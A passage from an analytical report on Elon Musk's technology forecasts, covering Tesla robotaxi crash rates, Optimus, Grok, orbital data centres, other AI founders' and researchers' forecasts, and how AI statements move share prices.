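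Crash records are harder to compare. Companies must report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in these reports from July 2025 to September 2026, including 24 in cars without a safety monitor on board. Those cars had driven nearly 2 million miles by then, or about 12 crashes per million miles. Because the number of crashes is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million miles.

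The crash reports include many minor bumps. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes Cybercabs hitting a pothole at 5 mph and being struck from behind in traffic. One low-speed crash in Austin sent someone to hospital. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Loynds also notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ended safely would not appear in a crash report.

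Tesla's driverless robotaxis had nine crashes up to the end of July and 15 in August and September, according to Motorhead's article. If mileage grew steadily between Tesla's announcements, the cars drove about half a million miles in the first period and 1.5 million in the second, and their crash rate fell from about 18 per million miles to about 10. The article's counts therefore do not show that the driverless cars have become less safe, despite the claim in its title that Tesla's robotaxis have.

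Tesla says in its own safety report that its driverless service caused no injuries, triggered no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists from 22 January to 18 October, according to 新浪网. Motorhead found a driverless crash in September that put someone in hospital. Both accounts can be correct if Tesla counts only injuries it considers its cars' fault, but outsiders then have to trust Tesla's judgement of fault.

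Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo itself reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The two percentages measure different kinds of crash.

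Tesla's rate of 12 can't fairly be compared with Waymo's 1.28, because the NHTSA reports include bumps that the institute's study probably left out. Dividing the 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox by Waymo's driverless miles gives roughly 8 to 10 per million miles, not far below Tesla's rate. This calculation is crude, because it counts Zoox's crashes but not its miles and ignores changes in the reporting rules. It suggests only that Tesla's record so far is not obviously terrible. Tesla needs far more miles to show that its cars prevent deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so even an average driver would probably cover 10 million miles without one.

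### Optimus

Musk announced a humanoid robot in August 2021 and said Tesla would probably have a prototype the next year. It did, and the prototype walked across a stage in September 2022. His later forecasts of when the robot would do useful work and go on sale have been less accurate.

| When Musk said it | What he forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | None |
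| Jan 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | No robot doing useful factory work by Jan 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Oct 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla might fall short of 10,000 robots, but he still expected several thousand. A year later he admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026). In the 30 months between April 2024 and October 2026, his forecast date for outside sales slipped by 24 months, or 0.8 months for every month that passed. The date has stayed at the end of 2027 since January 2026, although Musk now speaks of selling to industrial customers instead of the public.

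In October 2026 Tesla announced that the first production-quality robots had come off a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million a year. But Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or revenue in its results (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). Musk said the line would need at least another year to reach full speed, about 20,000 robots a week. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, he forecast that Tesla would be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

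The hands are the main mechanical problem. Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin, they can't heal. Musk also wants to be sure that a robot will not wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). This is difficult because Optimus has around 10,000 parts. If each part had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given month, and any failure stopped the robot, only 37% of robots would last the month.

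The robots' software is short of training data. Millions of Teslas record driving on ordinary roads, but no comparable fleet of robots records hand movements. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks, in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will start from human examples and then learn by trial and error, in simulation and in the real world.

There is little public evidence of what Tesla's Optimus robot can do. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots chatted with guests and served drinks, but people were helping to control them remotely. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla has shown few working tasks since the first prototype. In October 2026 Musk promised that a video would come within a month or two, showing Optimus doing things that nobody had programmed in advance. A video of one success would not show how often the robot fails,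 which matters more to a factory.

Musk also says nobody is close to Tesla in humanoid robots. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics are at least as far along, though they face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

### Grok

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". This was at least defensible as a claim about exam performance. xAI reported that the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and that a more expensive version running several copies at once scored 44.4% with tools. Few graduate students could answer that many specialist questions in so many fields. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked Grok 4 first, with 73 points on its index against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

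But graduate students mainly learn to do research, which those tests did not measure. Musk acknowledged that Grok sometimes lacked common sense and had not yet invented anything. He expected it to discover useful new technology by the end of 2026, and said it would almost certainly discover new physics within two years. The first deadline is less than a month away. Musk was roughly right that AI would soon make major discoveries, as it did in 2026, but he has so far been wrong to expect them from Grok. The mathematical breakthroughs came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

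In August 2025 Musk said Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year and would be "crushingly good". In November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026.

xAI's delays have been much shorter than Tesla's. Grok 3, which Musk had forecast for the end of 2024, appeared in February 2025 and went straight to the top of a popular ranking based on users' votes. By then several companies had trained similar models, so xAI knew what kind of system to build and roughly how much computing power it would take. Staying ahead proved harder. In July 2026 Musk conceded that Anthropic was leading, and by the autumn Epoch AI's indexes had OpenAI first in mathematics and Anthropic first in software engineering.

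### Data centres in orbit

In February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing power within two to three years. That puts the deadline between February 2028 and February 2029. Comparing the cost of the same computing in orbit and on the ground would be a fairly clear test of the forecast.

The appeal of putting data centres in orbit is solar power. Google, which is studying the idea as Project Suncatcher, says a solar panel in a suitable orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as the same panel on Earth. The satellites would also need no grid connection, which can take years to get for a large data centre. To make orbital data centres profitable, SpaceX has to solve at least three engineering problems.

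Musk's plan requires far cheaper launches. It assumes satellites that supply 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket at full capacity, putting one kilowatt into orbit would cost $15,000. A kilowatt of electricity on Earth costs about $600 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the launch alone would cost as much as 24 years of power. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost as much as about three years of power. Google expects launch prices to fall that far by the mid-2030s, several years after Musk's deadline, so Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, would have to reach that price sooner.

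Cooling is difficult because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate heat, and the power it gets rid of through a flat panel with two exposed faces is

P = 2εσAT⁴

where A is the panel's area, T its temperature in kelvins, σ a physical constant and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 27°C, the panel sheds about 830 watts per square metre, ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth. Each 100 kilowatts of chips would therefore need about 120 square metres of radiator, plus about 300 square metres of solar panels. To meet Musk's assumption, all of this and the chips would have to weigh one tonne, or under 2.5 kilograms per square metre. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but then the chips would run hotter too.

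Radiation can corrupt data and wear out electronics. Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam and found that the memory began to malfunction only after almost three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. That is encouraging, but the chips would also have to survive launch and years without repairs. A kilowatt's worth of AI chips costs tens of thousands of dollars, so losing even a few per cent of them each year could cost more than free sunlight saves.

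None of these problems makes the idea physically impossible, and SpaceX already runs thousands of communications satellites. The forecast may still come true, but its price and date are much more doubtful than the basic idea.

### Late, or wrong about what was hard?

Musk's defenders can point to SpaceX's reusable rockets as a case where early failures did not mean the idea was hopeless. SpaceX tried and failed to recover boosters with parachutes in its early years. In 2011 Musk presented a plan to land both stages of the Falcon 9 rocket upright. SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015, reused one in March 2017 and has since flown some of them more than 30 times. It gave up on recovering the Falcon 9's upper stage, but reusing boosters was enough to change the launch business.

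One view is that Musk sets impossible deadlines but eventually delivers much of what he promised. PitchBook's record of SpaceX's commitments fits this view, since the company delivered most of them but few on time. Tesla's taxi service fits it too, because it now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, which many critics said cars using only cameras would never do.

The self-driving forecasts also underestimated how much more reliable a car must become after it seems to drive well. In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". If a car at that time needed help every 10 miles and had to reach 100,000 miles before it could drive alone, it would have to improve 10,000-fold, which is about 13 doublings. After four doublings it would go 160 miles without needing help and most trips would feel perfect, but nine doublings would remain. Musk showed that he understood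 this principle in 2017, when he said that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough to sleep in, but he still thought the remaining improvement would take only two years.

Waymo calls the idea that a driver-assistance system can grow into full autonomy a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has a reason to say this, and it also misjudged the difficulty. In 2018 it planned a fleet that could make a million trips a day by 2022, but in October 2026 it was completing about 500,000 paid rides a week.

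If a project is merely late, the time remaining should shrink as work proceeds, even if slowly. From 2019 to 2023, Musk kept predicting that self-driving was about a year away, which fits better with his having misjudged the problem. Since 2025, with driverless or nearly driverless Teslas on the road, he has missed some dates by only weeks or months. Reusable rockets were also easier to forecast, because engineers could calculate what a landing required and see from each crash what had gone wrong.

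Musk's dates are most useful for the next step of something that already works, such as opening taxi services in more cities, provided the listener discounts the scale he promises. They are much less useful when something essential is still missing. Optimus does not yet have a durable hand or software for open-ended work, and orbital data centres need launch prices lower than any rocket has achieved. Musk's dates for both, in 2027 and 2028, resemble his 2015 date for complete autonomy more than his recent ones for taxis in Texas.

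## Have other technology founders forecast AI better?

Some have forecast AI better than Musk, although most of their forecasts of human-level AI are not due yet. Inventor Ray Kurzweil and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg have kept the same dates for more than a decade, while Musk's have moved by years. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have a mixed record on shorter-term forecasts. AI researchers and professional forecasters, who usually have less money at stake, have often made the opposite mistake of expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

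### What each of them forecast

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Jensen Huang | Nov 2023 | AI competitive with people on tests | Nov 2028 | Probably true already |
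| Masayoshi Son | June 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people | 2034 | Open |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Jan 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Wrong, if he meant the whole job |
| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to Sept 2025 | Late by about a year at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel winners in many fields | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 | Open |
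| Sam Altman | June 2025 | AI that can find new insights | End of 2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman | Oct 2025 | An automated research intern | Sept 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | Jan 2026 | 50% chance of AGI | 2030 | Open |

Simon, an economist who helped to found the field of AI, had no AI company to promote. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, concluded that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts often exaggerate it. Simon's mistaken forecast is therefore weak evidence of what most researchers expected at the time.

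Whether Kurzweil's forecast has come true depends on the rules of the Turing test. A machine passes if judges who converse with it by text can't tell it from a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of five-minute conversations. By that standard, a machine passed four years earlier than Kurzweil forecast. But the $20,000 bet he made on the same forecast in 2002, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, is still open, and its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

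In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and in 2023 he repeated the 2028 forecast. He means AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, a lower standard than Musk's "smarter than the smartest human". A 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens, so Legg can't be judged only on whether human-level AI arrives by 2028. Comparing him with his contemporaries is a better test, and most of them expected human-level AI at least a decade later.

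Much of the apparent disagreement among the other founders comes from how they define AGI. Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2023 that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people on tests within five years. Current models probably meet that standard already. Hassabis requires AGI to have every mental ability people have, including the ability to invent something like the theory of relativity. In 2023 he thought AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade, and in January 2026 he gave even odds by 2030. His dates have barely changed. His definition is so demanding that AI could meet Huang's standard years before meeting his.

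Forecasts of superintelligence are even harder to check. Son, who founded the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said in 2017 that a chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. In 2024 he expected AI to be 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years. The average IQ is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points, so an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, which no test could measure. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" but gave no date.

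Altman has moved his dates earlier. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which means March 2030 if he meant 2,000 and December 2032 if he meant 3,000. In February 2026 he said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. Musk had made a similar forecast at Davos the month before, that AI would be smarter than everyone combined, but his date was two or three years later. Altman also made a much less dramatic forecast, that AI would find new insights in 2026, and it was confirmed by the mathematical proofs AI produced that year.

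Amodei, like Musk, has sometimes given two dates for nearly the same event. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect AI with the intellect of a Nobel winner in late 2026 or early 2027. Four days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said it would take two years, three or "maybe four", and that he was perhaps 70 or 80% confident. The stated probability makes his forecast easier to grade than most of Musk's, but the deadline could still be either early 2027 or 2029.

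### Amodei's forecast about code

In the same talk, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and "may" write essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed the next day. He expected AI to write 20 to 30% of code, according to Fortune (2025), but gave no date.

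Amodei did not say whose code he meant, or whether code that nobody kept would count. The result depends heavily on both.

| What counts as code | AI's share | When | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in use across the industry | 20 to 25% | Autumn 2025 | Claude's estimate from surveys |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Oct 2025 | Outside estimate |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
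| All Anthropic's code, including scripts and experiments | Over 90% | Spring 2026 | Estimate by Anthropic's leaders |

The industry-wide figure is the weakest. The Information got it by asking Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast after six months, and Claude gave it an F. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that the forecast had not come true, but noted that AI's share of code is hard to measure across many industries.

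*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a more careful judgement of the forecast. Its author counted only merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase, and relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but closer to half across the company. The author took the forecast to imply roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, the forecast's Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

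A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that judging the forecast by Anthropic alone is generous to it, even though Anthropic's engineers have every reason to use Claude. The commenter argued that AI should be most useful for repetitive programs, and that a company inventing something new writes fewer of them.

Amodei defended the forecast instead of conceding that it was late. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).

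Anthropic's official figure four months later was lower. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reports the higher estimate, which includes scripts and experiments. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the share had reached 90% by October. Measured by merged code, Amodei's forecast of three to six months therefore took about 19 months to come true.

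All the later figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool it is measuring and published the May figure while preparing its IPO, as Fortune (2026) noted. But Anthropic's staff had already claimed a higher figure, and the company had little reason to publish a lower one, so "over 80%" is probably not badly inflated.

Amodei was wrong about the date but much closer than sceptics about the direction. The blogger John Gruber had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he thought that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. He was guessing, but at Anthropic the share had certainly risen far above Krishna's 30%.

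AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over, because people can now produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. That code raises AI's share without replacing any of their earlier work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

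### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI two goals and warned that the company might "totally fail": an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

Only OpenAI measured the result. It used an AI agent to sort records of its researchers' work by how long each task would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agents doing the tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

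OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 have no clear result. Leaving out the last group gives a success rate of 57%, but if all 30 were failures, the rate would be 40%. The classifier might also grade other AI agents too highly. An outside team could check for this by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the classifier's grades.

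A bigger problem is that the definition is loose. It covers some tasks that would take a researcher a few days but sets no success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completed one in ten of them or nine in ten. It also allows human help, so the many interventions do not disqualify the system.

The company also reported that its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes days agents spend on work that fails.

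OpenAI probably met its goal as it defined it, since its agents completed nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided by October. It set the date eleven months ahead and met it, which makes this one of the better forecasts by a founder. However, the definition does not require an agent to be able to learn the job over a summer, as an employer would expect of an intern.

### What past AI predictions looked like

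*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts, though it contains a well-known mistake. It draws on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

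The two researchers concluded that experts did no better than anybody else at predicting AI. Both agree that this was an error, which AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. So an AI researcher who gave an argument could count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil appeared in both groups.

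Armstrong later regrouped the data by the forecasters' occupation. People working specifically on AGI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The corrected study doesn't show whether experts are more accurate. AI Impacts suggests that AGI specialists gave such dates more often partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career. Publishers may also prefer exciting forecasts. Both selection effects apply to most of today's AI founders.

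Another part of the 2012 study has held up better. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people forecast well when they get quick feedback and progress depends mainly on effort, and badly when it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Amodei could follow the share of code Claude wrote week by week, and his forecast was off by about a year. Nobody gets such feedback on AGI. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, and it was proved 14 years later.

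*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up study that included Kurzweil's predictions, again found experts overconfident and argues that explicit models are better than unaided judgement. When a model is wrong, other people can see which assumption failed.

### Researchers and forecasting platforms

Surveys of researchers give a useful comparison because most respondents do not run an AI company.

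| When the survey took place | Who answered | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | Four groups, mostly AI specialists | 2040 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | About 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 |

The earliest of these surveys, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, got 170 replies. It asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person. People at AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, and a group of the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The later surveys, by Katja Grace and colleagues, set a higher standard by asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This change of question may account for the entire apparent move from 2040 to 2060.

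The shift between 2022 and 2023 is easier to interpret because the question stayed the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast moved 13 years closer in that year. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

The researchers' answers still depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116. The gap is hard to defend, since an occupation consists of tasks. Slow adoption by companies doesn't explain it, because the question was about when automation would be feasible. A median that can move by 69 years with the wording deserves little trust as a date, though a change in answers to the same question is still informative.

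Public platforms avoid some of this by fixing the test beforehand. Metaculus, whose forecasters give probabilities for possible dates, has a long-running AGI question that requires one system to pass four tests:

- a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine
- exams in dozens of academic subjects
- a set of programming problems
- assembling a complicated model car from its instructions

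The last test could delay the date until years after AI can do every job at a computer. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about five in early 2025. This is a much bigger revision than any Musk has made, and his recent ones have moved his dates later.

### When the cautious forecasters were wrong

Forecasters with no company to promote have underestimated AI in several cases that can now be checked. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to a later review by the Forecasting Research Institute. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

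In 2025, the institute's expert panel was asked about a harder task, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one in 2026, so the optimistic quarter gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the pessimistic quarter gets 0.49.

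Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050. By late 2025, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam exam, compared with the top student's 90. The researchers also expected AI to beat the best human players of the mobile game *Angry Birds* by about 2019, but it was still losing to them several years later. The forecasts that were too late come disproportionately from mathematics, where AI has improved fastest.

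On several recent questions, the later dates given by disinterested people were the worse forecasts. This weakens the common argument that the founders' dates must be hype because they are earlier.

### Detecting bias

Founders who are raising money benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon, but people who sincerely expect AGI soon are also more likely to start AI companies, so an early forecast alone is not evidence of bias. Stronger evidence would be a forecast that moved earlier after the speaker acquired a stake, and by more than the forecasts of people without one. In 2017, Musk predicted that AI would outdo people at everything between 2030 and 2040. By January 2026, he expected AGI that year. Researchers without his stakes also moved their forecasts earlier by more than a decade, so the size of his shift does not suggest that commercial interest caused it.

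The direction of the errors is more suspicious. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, whereas almost all of Musk's missed AI deadlines were too early, as was Amodei's for code. But Simon had nothing to sell, and his forecast was too early by far more. Some statements also run against the speaker's apparent interest. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A speaker can also have an interest in caution. IBM earns much of its money from human consultants and programmers, so Krishna had a reason to expect less from AI.

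Founders also see models months before outsiders do. If this knowledge helps, they should beat informed outsiders on forecasts of a few months and lose the advantage over ten years. Amodei's forecast about code is a small test. In October 2025, Redwood's author thought AI would be writing 90% of the code at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after Amodei's original forecast. That was still too early, but much closer than Amodei's three to six months. Redwood's author had seven more months of evidence, however, and a fair comparison would need both forecasts to be made on the same day.

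People also remember their correct forecasts better than their wrong ones. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions and help with programming. He may well be right, but his listeners had no list of what else the group predicted that year. Kurzweil published his predictions in a book, so others could check his own assessment of them. In 2010 he judged 86% of his forecasts for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct, while volunteers recruited by Armstrong later rated about 42% of them true or weakly true. A complete list of forecasts, written before anyone knows the results and graded by somebody else, guards against this bias.

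Vague definitions make all the other biases harder to detect. A scorer can fix this by writing down every reasonable meaning of a forecast and scoring each one. Amodei's forecast did not come true on time under most meanings, but it came close if throwaway scripts count, and he later spoke as if it had simply come true. A speaker who repeatedly picks the most flattering meaning afterward is probably biased, even if each choice is defensible on its own.

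### Musk's place in the group

Musk is among the boldest of these forecasters, but not always the boldest. The date he gave in March 2024 for AI smarter than any person was about three years earlier than Legg's date for a lower standard, but only about a year earlier than Amodei's official date. Altman has given an earlier date than Musk for AI that exceeds the intelligence of all people combined, and Son has forecast a far larger gap between machines and people than Musk has.

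Musk's dates are less stable than those of Kurzweil, who has kept his since 1999, and Legg, who has kept his since 2011. Musk has moved his date both earlier and later since 2023 without explaining what he had learned. A forecaster can keep a date out of stubbornness, though, and the researchers were right to abandon 2060 when the evidence changed.

Musk's missed AGI dates were less accurate than the shorter-range forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic, although those forecasts were easier to get right. OpenAI met its forecast of an AI research intern on schedule, under a loose definition, and AI began writing 90% of Anthropic's code about a year later than forecast. The dates that Kurzweil and Legg gave for AGI have not yet arrived. Musk has missed more often partly because he sets more deadlines, and closer ones.

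Musk's early dates may still prove more accurate than the cautious ones. His forecast of the end of 2025 will have been closer than the researchers' 2060 if AI reaches human level before about 2043, but closer than Kurzweil's 2029 only if that happens before about 2028.

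## How does a statement about AI enter a share price?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. A statement about AI can raise the share's price by persuading investors that those profits will be larger, more likely or sooner than they had thought. The new price is set by the next trade on the stock market or, if the company is private, by its next sale of shares. A higher price lets the company raise money more cheaply, and if it spends that money on chips and data centres, the statement may become more likely to come true.

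Any of these steps can fail, because investors may not believe the speaker or may have heard the same forecast many times. A few of Musk's posts have moved prices sharply. Most of the other measured effects are small, short-lived or hard to separate from ordinary price swings, and the main studies do not test forecasts of AGI.

### Valuing profits that may never arrive

The standard way to value a business is discounted cash flow. A dollar due in nine years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could earn a return on today's dollar in the meantime. The value today is therefore

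Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where C₁, C₂ and so on are the cash the business produces for its owners in each year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for taking a similar risk.

An AI business that does not exist yet would earn almost all its profits far in the future, so analysts often estimate what it would be worth at some later date and discount that figure to the present. For example, if investors require a 12% annual return, a business that will produce $400 billion for them in the year after that date, growing by 4% a year forever, would be worth $400 billion/(0.12 − 0.04), or $5 trillion, at that date.

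A hypothetical company might own such a business in nine years. If success were certain, the business would be worth $1.80 trillion today (5/1.12⁹). Because it isn't, investors can use scenario weighting, which means multiplying the value in each scenario by its probability and adding the results. In the simplest version, the business ends up worth either $5 trillion or nothing, so today it is worth $180 billion at a 10% chance of success and $541 billion at 30%.

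| Chance of success | Due in 9 years | Due in 12 years | Due in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 billion | $128 billion | $91 billion |
| 20% | $361 billion | $257 billion | $183 billion |
| 30% | $541 billion | $385 billion | $274 billion |

At a 30% chance of success, a three-year delay cuts the value from $541 billion to $385 billion. Lowering the chance to about 21%, with no delay, would reduce it by the same amount. An executive could therefore raise the share price just by sounding more confident about a date already given.

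A delay reduces investors' returns even if the business eventually succeeds. If investors still believe in the 30% chance and the original date, the value should grow by 12% a year as the date approaches, reaching $760 billion after three years. If the date slips by three years in that time, the business is still nine years away and worth $541 billion. Musk's date for AI smarter than all people combined has slipped by about a year each year.

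The value also depends on the discount rate. The same 30% chance is worth $750 billion at a rate of 8% and $394 billion at 16%. Some investors choose a high rate to allow for the chance that a project fails. If they also multiply by a 30% chance of success, they count the same risk twice.

### How far one statement should move a price

A forecast is evidence only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose investors give the invented business a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. If its chief executive is twice as likely to predict success when it is coming as when it is not, the odds double to 2 to 9, a chance of about 18%, and the value rises from $180 billion to $328 billion. If the chief executive would predict success either way, investors have learned nothing and the value should not change.

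A share price can change without every investor agreeing. The market price is the one the latest buyer and seller accepted, so when few shares are available to trade, as at SpaceX's debut, a small group of enthusiasts can set the value of the whole company. In a private funding round, a single investor can set it. If one pays $10 billion for a 5% stake, the company is valued at $200 billion, even if everyone else would have refused that price.

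Investors who doubt a forecast can bet against the company by selling its shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But a short seller loses money if the price rises, and the loss has no limit. Someone who correctly expects the forecast to fail can therefore run out of money before its deadline.

### Measuring the reaction

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a price. They subtract the return that the stock would probably have had anyway:

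Abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

Researchers predict the stock's return from how it moved with the market in the weeks or months before the event. If it usually moves 2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 1% on a day when the stock rises 5%, the predicted return is 2% and the abnormal return is 3%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

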